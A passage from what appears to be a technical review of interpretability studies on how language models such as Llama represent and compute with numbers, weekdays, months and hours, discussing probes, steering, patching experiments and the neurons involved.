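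Transformers trained on ordinary text seem to converge on more than the frequencies. Fu and colleagues read remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models ranging from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Kadlčík and colleagues found an exception in OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe works poorly on them. That model still gets only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, so a model can add very well without clearly sinusoidal embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues did not test it in their layer experiments, which excluded models above 30 billion parameters.

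### From reading a number to using it

Štefánik and colleagues used steering to test whether the waves affect a model's answers. They gave models prompts of the form "The result of x₁ × x₂ is" and trained a probe at each layer to read the correct result. For each number y they then constructed a vector e(y) that the probe would read as y. Whenever the model was going to answer incorrectly, they mixed the vector for the correct answer into its activation h:

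h* = αh + (1 − α)e(y)

With the best α for each setting, this corrected up to 30 percent of the errors in multiplication and up to 42 percent in division, depending on the layer. The team takes this as evidence that a more precise wave pattern makes the model more accurate. But e(y) also supplies the correct answer, so the gain could come from the answer itself. The steering probes had up to 2,000 waves, enough to affect a large part of a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions. Because the team fitted a new probe at each layer, the experiment doesn't show whether a vector made for one layer would work at another.

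Kadlčík and colleagues ran an earlier intervention that does not supply the model with the answer. They adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers that their probe had decoded incorrectly in Llama 3 1B until the probe decoded them correctly. Errors on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent, and errors on multiplications fell from 8.5 to 7.7 percent. This is a small test, with only four numbers, but it suggests that the model makes some use of the pattern.

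Other models contain readable quantities that they don't use in the expected way. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find a chosen digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the digit's position, counting from zero on the right, the answer is the whole part of N/B^D, reduced modulo B. At the token for D, a linear probe could read N/B^D very accurately at many layers, which makes it look as if the model calculates this quotient and passes it on.

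Darade and Thorat replaced what the answer tokens received from the D token with the corresponding values from another prompt. If the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed, although the quotient was different. If it differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The answer tokens therefore used the position from the D token and did not use the quotient. Probes could read the intermediate quantities fairly well even before training, when the network had no algorithm.

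Large models show a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model can do. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained probes that picked the larger of two numbers more than 90 percent of the time. When asked directly, the models were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), which examines why models fail at counting, fitted a separate probe at each layer of Qwen3-8B, and the probes read the correct count almost perfectly at every layer. Wrong answers don't prove that a model ignores the information, since it may use it badly, but they do show that information readable at every layer doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

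*Beyond the Readout* (2026) used distributed alignment search to learn the subspace in which patching changes the number a model gives, and measured how much the Fourier planes overlap with it. The overlap was greater than chance but far from complete. Over the directions compared, the mean squared cosine was 13.1 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6 percent in Gemma 4 12B, equivalent to typical angles of about 69 and 81 degrees. Steering along the Fourier planes made the intended number the top prediction in 52 percent of cases in Llama. In Gemma, it succeeded about 5 percent of the time, close to chance, at every layer and token position tested.

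## Do the circles stay in place when the text or the question changes?

Changing the text before a weekday shifts the weekday circle and alters its size, but hardly rotates it. Gupta and colleagues found this at the weekday's own token in Llama-3.1-8B by running tens of thousands of web excerpts with each of the seven days in turn. A question that comes after a date can't affect the date's own token, because attention only brings in information from earlier tokens. It can affect the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) found a circle of dates there for one question and separate clusters for others, although the wording of the questions may explain the clusters.

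### Seven versions of each excerpt

Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts, each ending in a weekday, from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. One excerpt, for example, stops partway through a description of a company's business hours, and another ends with the day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson talked to reporters. Removing near-duplicates left 49,678 excerpts. For each one, the team read the activations at the weekday token, at layer 28 of 32. They used the activations from 16,879 excerpts to find the plane of the circle, then projected those from the other 32,799, which came from different documents, into that plane.

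The activations formed a blurred circle. Those for the same day had a root mean square distance from their average of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so many activations must lie closer to another day's average than to their own.

A context could cause this scatter by shifting all seven days by the same vector. A Monday found where Tuesdays usually lie would then still be in its usual place on the circle, but the whole circle would have moved. The context could also rotate the circle or move the days separately, and then the same Monday would have moved towards Tuesday. One excerpt isn't enough to tell these cases apart because it gives only one point on its circle.

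Gupta and colleagues therefore replaced the day at the end of every excerpt with each of the other six. The first 15 tokens stay the same, and so do their activations, because those tokens can't receive information from the last one. Any difference at the last token therefore comes from the day alone. The last token's seven activations, one for each day, show the whole circle in that context. The team then subtracted their average from each, which removes any shift that all the days share.

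Suppose a context moves each day's point 0.6 radii to the right. The average of the points moves by the same amount, so subtracting it puts the circle back in place. If the context rotates the circle by 30 degrees about its centre, the average doesn't move. Subtracting it doesn't undo the rotation, and each point is still about half a radius from its usual position.

After the subtraction, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven distinct clusters, each in its day's usual direction. In terms of squared distance, the shared shift accounts for about seven-eighths of the original scatter. Even if everything left over were rotation, the typical angle would be about 13 degrees, a quarter of the gap between two days. The true figure should be lower, because the contexts also change the size of the circle. (When Gupta and colleagues put clock times before the day, these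 too moved it by no more than about 6 degrees around the circle.)

A circular probe fitted to one kind of text may still misread days in another, because the circle can shift even when its plane and orientation stay the same. A sideways shift of 0.48 radii is enough to make the probe read Monday as one of its neighbours, and the typical shared shift here was about 0.6 radii. Subtracting the average over all the new texts would only partly correct this, because each excerpt also has its own shift.

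### What a fixed plane can miss

The experiment is much more sensitive to rotation within the plane than to tilting of the plane. When a circle tilts around one of its diameters, its projection becomes narrower, but the days keep roughly the same order and directions. A tilt of 47 degrees would move the projected days by only 0.23 radii, which is as much as all the remaining scatter. The results are therefore compatible with moderate tilts, but they rule out the circle lying in an unrelated plane for each context, because most of the projections would then be tiny. One could measure the tilts by fitting a plane to the seven versions of each excerpt and computing the principal angles between the planes.

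Layer 28 is a hard test of stability because attention has by then repeatedly added information from the preceding words. But in calendar questions, changing the day at its own token stops affecting the answer by layer 22, so the model may no longer use the circle that stays stable at layer 28.

Gupta and colleagues report a simpler test at other layers, using the same kind of text. From the earliest layers onwards, they could decode the day at the weekday token almost perfectly on held-out excerpts. They did not apply one layer's plane to another layer, so the experiment shows stability across texts but does not test it across layers.

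Decoding fell close to chance at the tokens after the weekday, apart from a few scattered layers. This happened both with the subspace from the weekday token and with a new one fitted at the later position, so the day had not just moved to a different subspace. The circle at these positions had only about a tenth of its usual radius in the layer 28 plane. In calendar questions, by contrast, attention copies the day to the last token. Llama therefore seems to copy the day to later tokens when a task requires it, but mostly not in ordinary prose.

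### Giving the days a new order

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the seven days of the week in a new order, which web text seldom does. They placed the shuffled days on a ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences made up of neighbours on that ring. With enough of these examples, the model learned to follow a day with one of its new neighbours. The researchers then averaged the recent activations for each day and looked at the principal components of the averages.

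At layer 21, the first two components still showed the calendar circle, and the prompt had added a ring in the new order in the third and fourth.

Words without a strong order of their own moved to match the prompt. When the prompt put "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides of a ring, the two were still close together at layer 6, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other in the first two components. The calendar circle seems to resist change because training has made it so strong.

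Two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence about subspaces. First, Park and colleagues computed the principal components from the shuffled prompts themselves, so the calendar circle could lie in a somewhat different plane there than in ordinary text. Second, some shuffled orders would produce a ring even if the prompt had no effect. Calendar representations can have planes beyond the main one. The theory predicts the next plane for the months, and the equivalent plane for the week places day k at an angle of 4πk/7, which makes days three apart neighbours. A shuffled order that links such days would match this plane exactly, so the experiment needs several different orders, or a comparison with prompts that keep the week in its usual order.

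### Scoring a shape

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), the method that Tiblias and colleagues introduced, measures how well a set of activations fits a shape chosen in advance. Each activation has a label y. For dates, this is the position in the year, from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. The researcher specifies a shape by stating how far apart it places any two labels. On a circle of radius 1, this distance is the length of a chord:

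d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Dates half a year apart are at a distance of 2, the full diameter, while 31 December and 1 January are at the same point. For a straight line, the distance is δ. For clusters, it is 0 if two labels are the same and 1 if they differ.

Next, ordinary multi-dimensional scaling finds a set of points with these distances between them. A regression then finds the matrix W that best maps the activations to those points. If the chosen shape is a circle, the method amounts to fitting a circular probe. Its advantage is that it works for any shape a researcher can describe by distances.

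To compare shapes, Tiblias and colleagues compute the stress on activations that they left out of the fit:

S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

Both sums run over all pairs. A stress of zero means every distance is exactly right. The paper gives scores as −log S, so a higher score means a better fit. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 2.5 corresponds to a typical error of about 29 percent in the distances, and a score of 7 to about 3 percent.

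As a control, the team shuffled the labels, which should destroy any real structure. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the scores for the date circle and the season clusters fell to about 1.0, so the method doesn't find good fits in arbitrary data. But because W can be any linear map, several shapes may fit the same activations well. In the same model, the average scores for dates over 500 resampled datasets were 2.27 for a circle, 2.15 for a semicircle and 1.85 for a line.

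### The same dates, different questions

Each prompt describes three people who do the same thing on different dates. In one example, Emily mows the lawn on 8 December, Blake on 30 April and Walker on 27 June. The prompt ends just before a name. In the date task, the model has to name the first person to have done it. In the season task, it has to name the only person who did it in a given season, such as fall, and in the temperature task, the only person who did it in a cold month or a warm one. The label is the correct person's date, season or temperature.

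Tiblias and colleagues tested seven shapes at every layer. At the last token of the prompt, the circle scored best for the date task and clusters for the season task, in all five instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Date task: circle score | Date task: correct answers | Season task: cluster score | Season task: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.50 | 81% | 7.03 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.48 | 39% | 6.63 | 66% |
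| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.91 | 93% | 6.05 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.27 | 36% | 8.50 | 26% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.97 | 38% | 7.41 | 29% |

The temperature task also produced clusters, but it can't show how they are arranged. It has only two labels, warm and cold, and a line can match the single distance between them as well as any other shape can. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge this.

They conclude from these results that models change how they represent dates to suit the question, keeping the dates in a circle when their order matters and sorting them into groups when the question is about a category. This is plausible, but the season clusters could have a simpler source, because the question itself names the season. When the prompt ends with "in fall is", the correct person's date is always in the fall, so the label is always "fall". Attention could produce four clean clusters at the last token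 by copying the season word from the position before it, without using the dates.

Some of the results favour this explanation. In Llama 3.2 3B, the season clusters fit best at layer 2. That is very early for the model to have compared three dates with a season, and it is one layer before the date circle is clearest even at the date's own token. Qwen has the tightest clusters of the five models, yet it names the right person only 26 percent of the time, less than the 33 percent expected from guessing among the three names. The team fitted the shapes only to prompts that the model had answered correctly, but at this accuracy many of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

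The circle in the date task can't come from the question, which mentions no date. But it may not represent the correct person's date specifically. In the two examples of this task in the paper's appendix, the three dates lie within about a month of one another. A model that picked up only the approximate time of year from the passage would produce nearly the same circle. This would also explain how Qwen can have the best circle but close to chance accuracy.

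The shape of the season clusters is also uncertain. If the four seasons form tight clusters that span three dimensions, a linear map can move them into any arrangement, including a square or a line. In Llama 3.2 3B, clusters at equal distances scored 6.85 on the resampled data, against 6.52 for a circle and 6.31 for a line. The difference is statistically reliable across many resamplings, but small compared with the difference between any of these scores and the control.

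Finally, clusters at the last token don't show that the circle has disappeared there. SMDS tests one shape with one set of labels at a time, and the labels in the season task contain no dates. The last token could encode a circle of dates in one plane and a season in other dimensions, as Llama did with two orders of the week in the experiment with shuffled days. To test this, one could use only prompts that ask about spring, so that the season word never varies, and fit both shapes to the three people's dates. If the dates formed a circle at the last token, the question would not have reshaped them. If they formed seasonal groups, the clusters could not have come from the question.

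### From the date to the end of the prompt

Tiblias and colleagues also scored the shapes at the last token of the date, the last token of the prompt, and the name the model gives as its answer. In the early layers, the structure is clearest at the date. In later layers, it spreads to the end of the prompt and to the answer, where the fit is noticeably worse. In Llama 3.2 3B, the best date circle is at layer 3 for the date token and at layer 6 for the end of the prompt. The team suggests that the shapes are noisier at later tokens because those tokens have accumulated more information from the context.

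They interpret this as evidence that models pass whole shapes from one token to another. As with the number helix, though, a copied circle can end up in a new plane. Tiblias and colleagues fitted a new W at each layer and token, which would find the circle whether or not its plane had changed. Their results show that the shape reappears at the later tokens, but not whether it lies in the same subspace.

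Copying doesn't always preserve the shape. In a task about times of day, three people each do something at a stated time, and the prompt then gives the current time and asks who did it last. The times form a clear circle at their own tokens, but Tiblias and colleagues found no well-organized structure at the end of the prompt using SMDS. They suggest that the time of the action and the current time interfere with each other there. One would expect this if attention copied two circles into the same plane, because only the sum of the two positions would remain. Alternatively, the last token may not hold the time at all.

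In a task about durations, where the prompts state when an event starts and how long it lasts, SMDS instead found a flat sheet, with duration along one axis and the day of the year along the other. The team's method allowed no other shape for labels with two parts, so this result isn't evidence that the model itself arranged the dates along a line instead of a circle.

### Does the model need the subspace?

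To find out whether the model uses these subspaces, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the activation at the end of the date, at the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. They drew noise ε with as many coordinates as the subspace has dimensions, and converted it back into a full-length vector:

x* = x + W⁻¹ε

W is not a square matrix, so W⁻¹ here must be a pseudoinverse. Adding noise to the subspace found by SMDS lowered accuracy on the date task from 81 to 45 percent, not far above the 33 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy fell gradually as the noise grew, and a two-dimensional subspace was enough to produce the effect. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues report in an earlier version of *Shape Happens* that noise in a random subspace changed accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect until the subspaces reached about 100 of the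 model's 3,072 dimensions.

The model evidently relies on something in the subspace that SMDS found. But the comparison with random subspaces is a weaker test than it looks, because a random plane in 3,072 dimensions barely overlaps any particular feature. Noise in such a plane would do little harm even if the date were spread over dozens of dimensions. W also shrinks the activations to fit a circle of radius 1, so converting the noise back enlarges it. The comparison is fair only if the noise in the random subspace is equally large. The largest noise had a variance of 50, or a standard deviation of about seven times the circle's radius in each dimension, which would move the activation far from any real date.

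Adding noise to the subspace also can't show that the circular arrangement matters, because it would do the same damage if the model stored the twelve months there as unrelated points. A better test is to move an activation from one date to another and check whether the model gives the corresponding answer, as Engels and colleagues did with weekdays.

The tokens that the noise leaves untouched help explain its effects. In a time such as 19:37, the final token contains only the minutes, and the hour is usually enough to answer the question. A related task about parts of the day was the least affected by noise, even when the team added it to the whole activation at the final token. For dates, the noise had the strongest effect at the first layer. The team thinks information about the date spreads quickly to other tokens, from which the model can partly rebuild it. The noise badly distorted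 the circle at the end of the prompt, but later layers still formed a roughly organized shape.

The experiment added noise only to the date's own token, so it supports a causal role for the subspace at that token. It does not show whether the model uses the circle or the season clusters at the end of the prompt.

### Context before and after the word

The results for weekdays in web text and dates in questions are compatible because the two experiments changed the text on opposite sides of the word. Gupta and colleagues changed the words before the weekday. The model could have used those words to rearrange the circle, so the lack of rotation is a finding about the model. Tiblias and colleagues changed the question after the dates. Given the same three sentences, the activations at the date tokens are identical at every layer whichever question follows. This stability follows from the design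 of the transformer, which lets activations differ only from the question onwards.

Layer depth, as well as position, affects whether a representation stays the same. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) examined a task in which the context follows paths on a hidden grid. As the context grew longer, the representation in the early layers stayed the same, while those in the middle and late layers reorganized. The weekday circle at layer 28 is therefore more stable than its depth alone would suggest, perhaps because ordinary prose seldom requires the model to do anything new with a weekday.

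A prompt that puts the question first would combine the two designs. If it asked who was born in summer and then listed the birthdays, the model would process each date with the question already in context, so it could group the dates by season at the date tokens. Projecting those activations into a plane fitted to prompts with the question at the end would show whether the circle stays in the same plane.

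## Do months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers share a subspace when the model calculates?

In Llama-3.1-8B, calendar questions and plain additions use overlapping subspaces at one point in the calculation, which Feucht and colleagues located at layer 18 of 32, at the last token of the prompt. There the model represents the result of "six months after August" as the number 14, much as it does for 6 + 8, and only later converts it to February. The calendar circle is visible across layers at the token that names the month. At the last token, circular probes don't detect it when the sum forms, and detect it reliably only from layers 22 to 25.

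### From August to 14 to February

To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. A model could instead use the Clock algorithm with a period of 12, which finds the answer by rotating around a circle. If each month takes up 30 degrees and January is at 30 degrees, August is at 240. Adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of February.

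Feucht and colleagues studied four tasks: questions about months, weekdays and hours of the day, and additions of two numbers from 1 to 100. The calendar questions covered every starting value and added up to two full cycles, so a month question could add from 1 to 24 months.

To find where the calculation takes place, they first replaced the whole residual-stream vector at one token with the vector from another prompt. The number to add reaches the last token by layer 15. When they patched that token from a prompt such as "two days after Monday" into one such as "five days after Thursday", Llama added two days to Thursday in 81 percent of cases. Patching the starting day at its own token stops working after about layer 17, which suggests that an attention head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. Attention runs before the MLP within a layer, so both inputs are in place when the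 layer 18 MLP runs. After that layer, patching the last token transfers the other prompt's answer.

### The same step in every task

Replacing a whole vector can't show which directions in it matter. Feucht and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find small subspaces at the last token for three variables: the starting value, the number to add and the result. For example, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. They trained each subspace on a single task, using 3,584 pairs of prompts, and tested it on 512 other pairs. They used only prompts that Llama answers correctly.

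The table gives the share of patches at layer 18 that produced the expected answer. The subspaces have eight dimensions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for the other two tasks.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Number to add, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

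After the MLP runs, accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 points. The MLP has evidently combined the inputs, so changing one of them at that token no longer has the expected effect. The same thing happens at this MLP in the other tasks.

Before this step, plain addition differs from the calendar tasks. Even with 16 dimensions, DAS could not cleanly separate the two numbers being added, and Feucht and colleagues think the two numbers' representations may be more fused. The model therefore represents the results of these tasks more similarly than their inputs.

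The four tasks could use the same MLP but keep their results in unrelated subspaces, so Feucht and colleagues measured how much the subspaces overlap. They computed the principal angles between the subspaces of different tasks and averaged the cosines. An average of 1 means that the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one. For the subspaces that hold the results, the average rises around layers 16 to 20, far above its value for 1,000 random pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces. (The expected value for random subspaces of that size in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.05.) The subspaces for the two inputs also overlap more than expected by chance just before the layer 18 MLP.

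The comparison with random subspaces makes the overlap look somewhat stronger than it is. To stabilize training, the team started each DAS run inside the principal components that account for at least 90 percent of the variance. If the last token varies along similar directions in all four tasks, the runs start closer together than random subspaces would be, and some of that closeness could remain after training. Random subspaces drawn from the same components would be a fairer baseline. The rise around layer 18 is harder to explain this way, because the team used the same starting method at every layer.

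### Moving a sum from one task to another

Patching between tasks provides better evidence, because it tests whether the model can use a result computed for one task in another. For each pair of tasks, Feucht and colleagues joined the two result subspaces into one larger subspace, then copied the coordinates in this joint subspace from a prompt for one task into a prompt for the other.

If the model represents calendar results as numbers, patching from "6+8=" into any month question should produce February. At layer 18, such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time in all three calendar tasks. Guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time for months, 14 percent for weekdays and 4 percent for hours. For months, the patches gave the predicted answer about as often as unpatched Llama answers comparable questions correctly. The patched model output the number 14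 only in the hours task, where the answers are numbers.

In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition should produce 14. Patches from month questions gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and they never made a month more probable. This direction is more informative because it shows the number before the model reduces it to a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced different numbers after patching. They would be at the same point on a circle of twelve months, so the subspace must contain more than a position on that circle.

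The patches also show that when Llama gets a month question wrong, it has often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. In 63 percent of the patches from such questions into additions, the output was the correct sum. For example, Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, and the correct sum there is 30.

Feucht and colleagues call the extra 100 an echo. Patching from "six months after August" raises the probability of 114 as well as 14, and 114 sometimes ends up more probable. They suggest that Llama does not need to represent the hundreds in calendar questions, because the sums are always small. The number circles would also produce this pattern. Their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. If the patch conveys only those positions, something else in the addition prompt must determine whether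 the answer is above 100.

The patches could succeed even if two tasks used different subspaces, because the team copied both subspaces at once. Suppose the model stored month sums in one subspace and addition sums in another, at right angles to the first. The patch would copy the month sum into the month subspace, and it could still work if the layers after 18 read from both subspaces, even during an addition. A successful patch of the addition subspace alone would rule this out, because it would require the model to have stored the month sum there. Even without that test, the result establishes a shared role, because the later layers can use a sum from one task in another.

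### Why is Monday 5?

Weekdays fit the pattern only if Monday is counted as 5. With Monday as 1, "five days after Monday" has a sum of 6, but patching it into an addition produces 10, and the same shift of four appears throughout. The team also had to count Monday as 5 to predict the answers when they patched from additions into weekday questions.

Feucht and colleagues can't explain the shift. They suspect that weekdays, unlike months, have no standard numbering, and they found only noisy similarities between the embeddings of weekdays and numbers. In the output weights that score each possible next token, "Tuesday" is most similar to "16", which fits a numbering where Tuesday is 6 if the model ignores the tens digit. In a separate steering experiment, the numbering that worked best had Saturday as 0, which they also couldn't explain.

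These two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5 and the count continues, Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11, the next Monday is 12 and the next Friday is 16. The last digits run from 0 to 6, as they do when Saturday is 0. The steering for weekdays used only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, which depend only on the last digit, so it would have been the same for 0 and 10. This would leave one puzzle instead of two, which is why the count should start at 5.

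The shift also shows how two tasks can share a subspace but label its positions differently. A number probe applied to a weekday question might decode the model's internal sum correctly and still appear to be off by four every time.

### Steering calendar answers with probes trained on addition

DAS finds a subspace but doesn't show how the numbers are arranged in it. Feucht and colleagues expected circles with base-10 periods, like those in the number helix. To find them, they trained two linear probes for each period T from 1 to 150, one to predict sin(2πn/T) and the other cos(2πn/T) from the last token of an addition with sum n. The signal appeared around layer 15, when the inputs start to reach the last token. It was strong at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 and more diffuse above that, so for longer periods the team chose 50 and 100, following Kantamneni and Tegmark.

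These probes had seen only additions, yet they showed the same circles in the month, weekday and hour tasks at layer 18. To find out whether the model uses the circles there, the team steered with them. For each period, they read the two coordinates c and s from the activation, computed the radius

r = √(c² + s²)

and moved the activation so that the new coordinates were

(αr cos 2πn′/T, αr sin 2πn′/T)

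where n′ is the intended sum and α a scaling factor. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, so Llama should answer July. Steering to n′ = 6 puts the activation at 216 degrees on the period-10 circle and 72 degrees on the period-5 circle, and the answer should become June.

Averaged over prompts, this steering moved most of the probability to the intended answer in all four tasks. This is good evidence that the circles have a causal role outside addition, since no calendar prompt had influenced the probes. However, the team used the calendar tasks' DAS subspaces to choose which periods to steer in each task.

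Individual prompts gave much noisier results. Steering worked well for "seven months after January" and largely failed for "three months after January".

The averages also depend on scaling every circle to ten times its natural size. Feucht and colleagues suspect this means the circles alone don't fully override the later computation. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, calls its story "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason in its plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

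The DAS patches needed no such amplification. For months, they changed the result correctly in 85 percent of tests by replacing eight dimensions with values from real prompts. Steering months used five periods, which amount to about nine dimensions, so a lack of dimensions doesn't explain the difference. The DAS subspace must contain something useful that the probes' directions miss or capture only weakly. One candidate is information about the tens digit. Sums of 4 and 14 have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but 4 means April and 14 means February, so the model also needs some measure of size. For months, only probes with periods up to 10 overlapped strongly with the DAS subspace.

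### Twenty-eight neurons

The layer 18 MLP is where the inputs turn into a sum, so Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible. In this kind of MLP, each neuron has three vectors. Two of them, the gate vector g and the up vector u, read from the incoming activation h, and the neuron multiplies the two readings:

activity = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

SiLU is a smooth function that keeps large positive values and pushes negative ones close to zero. The neuron then multiplies its third vector by this activity and adds the result to the residual stream.

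The team projected each neuron's output vector onto the DAS subspace for the result and selected the neurons whose projection was more than 0.4 times as long as the vector. This gave 28 neurons for addition (about 0.2 percent of the MLP), 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. Apart from one neuron in the hours task, every neuron selected for a calendar task was also among the 28 for addition. This is consistent with the result subspaces overlapping but doesn't prove it, because a vector can pass the 0.4 threshold for two subspaces at right angles.

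To test the neurons' role, the team set their activity to zero, then zeroed all the other neurons in the MLP instead. The calendar figures are for questions that add at most one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in that MLP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
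| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution in all four tasks. They also matter when the question is worded differently. When the question was what day it will be in a given number of days, Llama's accuracy was 95 percent with the neurons and 50 percent without them.

Even without these 28 neurons, Llama answers half of the hour questions correctly, so other layers or parts of the network must contribute. Accuracy drops most on addition, perhaps because it has many more possible answers. The team probably also missed some neurons, especially ones with long periods. This is suggested by the test with only the 28 active, where most of the new errors in addition come from sums of two large numbers.

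Each neuron fires periodically as the sum increases and writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The period-5 neurons represent this remainder jointly. Each adds a vector to the period-5 plane, with a length set by its activity, and the sum of these vectors points roughly to the position for 2. Other groups of neurons do the same on the other circles.

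The circle with the shortest period helps the model separate the correct answer from nearby numbers. One neuron fires when the model adds an even number and an odd one, and another fires when it adds two even numbers. When the team switched off only these two neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

The multiplication inside each neuron may explain how the model combines two inputs. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons use one of their two vectors, gate or up, mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the number of hours to add. In one of these neurons, the gate vector responds to hours divisible by five, and the up vector responds when the number to add is one more than a multiple of five. The Clock algorithm needs products of this kind, such as cos x cos y, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Feucht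 and colleagues do not show that Llama's neurons carry out the trigonometric identities exactly. In plain addition, all 28 neurons respond to both inputs through both vectors, so these shared neurons work somewhat differently across tasks.

### Where does the calendar circle go?

If Llama answered by rotating along the calendar circle, the circle should appear at the last token as the model computes the sum. The circular probes didn't reliably detect it there until layers 22 to 25, although DAS could already patch the result after layer 18.

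The probes alone don't prove there is no calendar circle at layer 18, because Feucht and colleagues searched only the five leading principal components. That search could miss a circle that accounts for little of the variation. Engels and colleagues found the answer's circle at the last token of Mistral 7B only after subtracting the two inputs' contributions. The cross-task patches are stronger evidence against a calendar circle at layer 18, since they produced different numbers for 9 and 21. The circle's late appearance then makes sense as part of the conversion from 14 to February. How Llama makes that conversion is still unknown, because Feucht and colleagues analysed only the addition.

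This account is compatible with the earlier finding that moving a day around its circle changes the answer. Engels and colleagues moved the starting day at its own token, before attention had copied it to the end of the prompt. Suppose a similar intervention in Llama-3.1-8B changes August to September. The number 9 would reach the addition step instead of 8, the sum would be 15, and the answer would be March. A model that calculated by rotation would also give March, so the intervention can't show which method the model uses. Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues' result for this distinction between a circular representation and a circular computation.

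Together, the two findings imply that the model turns a position on the circle into a number somewhere between the intervention and layer 18. Attention probably can't do this alone, because each head applies a linear map to what it copies. Any linear reading of the month circle rises and falls once a year, so it can't produce the alternation between odd and even months that the parity neurons need. Engels and colleagues replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average, which would have removed any separate record of parity, so if the model uses parity, some nonlinear step must rebuild it. Their patching experiments suggest a place for this step, since MLPs at the tokens for the starting day and the number of days contribute to the answer before attention copies the two inputs. However, they worked with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the base-10 mechanism is established only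 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The same division between tokens appears in other models. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, changed months, days and clock hours in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. To change one month to another, they added the difference between the two months' average activations. At the token for the starting month, this worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. At the last token, where they used averages for the predicted month, it worked in roughly the last third.

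Base-10 addition could help explain why changing the last token works only so late in Llama. The average for a predicted March combines prompts with a sum of 3 and prompts with a sum of 15. While the model represents these sums as different numbers, the average mixes the two, so adding it should do little. Once the model has converted both sums to March, the average describes the answer well. Haim and McNamee didn't test this explanation.

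### Errors at the turn of the year

If a model calculates by rotation, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January", because a circle of months has no starting point. If it uses base-10 addition, the November question takes an extra step, because 11 + 4 = 15 and there is no 15th month.

Llama makes far more mistakes on questions that need this step. It answers every month question correctly when the sum stays within the first cycle, but only 55 percent of them when the sum goes past 12. Weekdays and hours show similar gaps, but the comparison exaggerates them because every question that adds more than a full cycle is in the group that wraps around. The last column of the table leaves those questions out. Its figures follow from the accuracies in the paper and the number of prompts in each group.

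| Task | No wrap-around | Wrap-around, all questions | Wrap-around, adding at most one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% | 67% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% | 89% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% | 94% |

For months, the gap remains large. For weekdays, most of it came from questions that add more than a week, and for hours, from questions that add more than a day. The weekday comparison also assumes that the count starts with Monday as 1, which the patching results contradict, so it may place the start of the week on the wrong day.

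Wording and scoring also affect the month errors. Haim and McNamee began their prompts with "Let's do some calendar math" and counted the highest-scoring of the twelve months as the answer. With this setup, the same model was right on 95 percent of 144 questions that each add at most twelve months to a starting month. Even if every mistake was on a question that wraps past December, the model still answered about nine in ten of those correctly.

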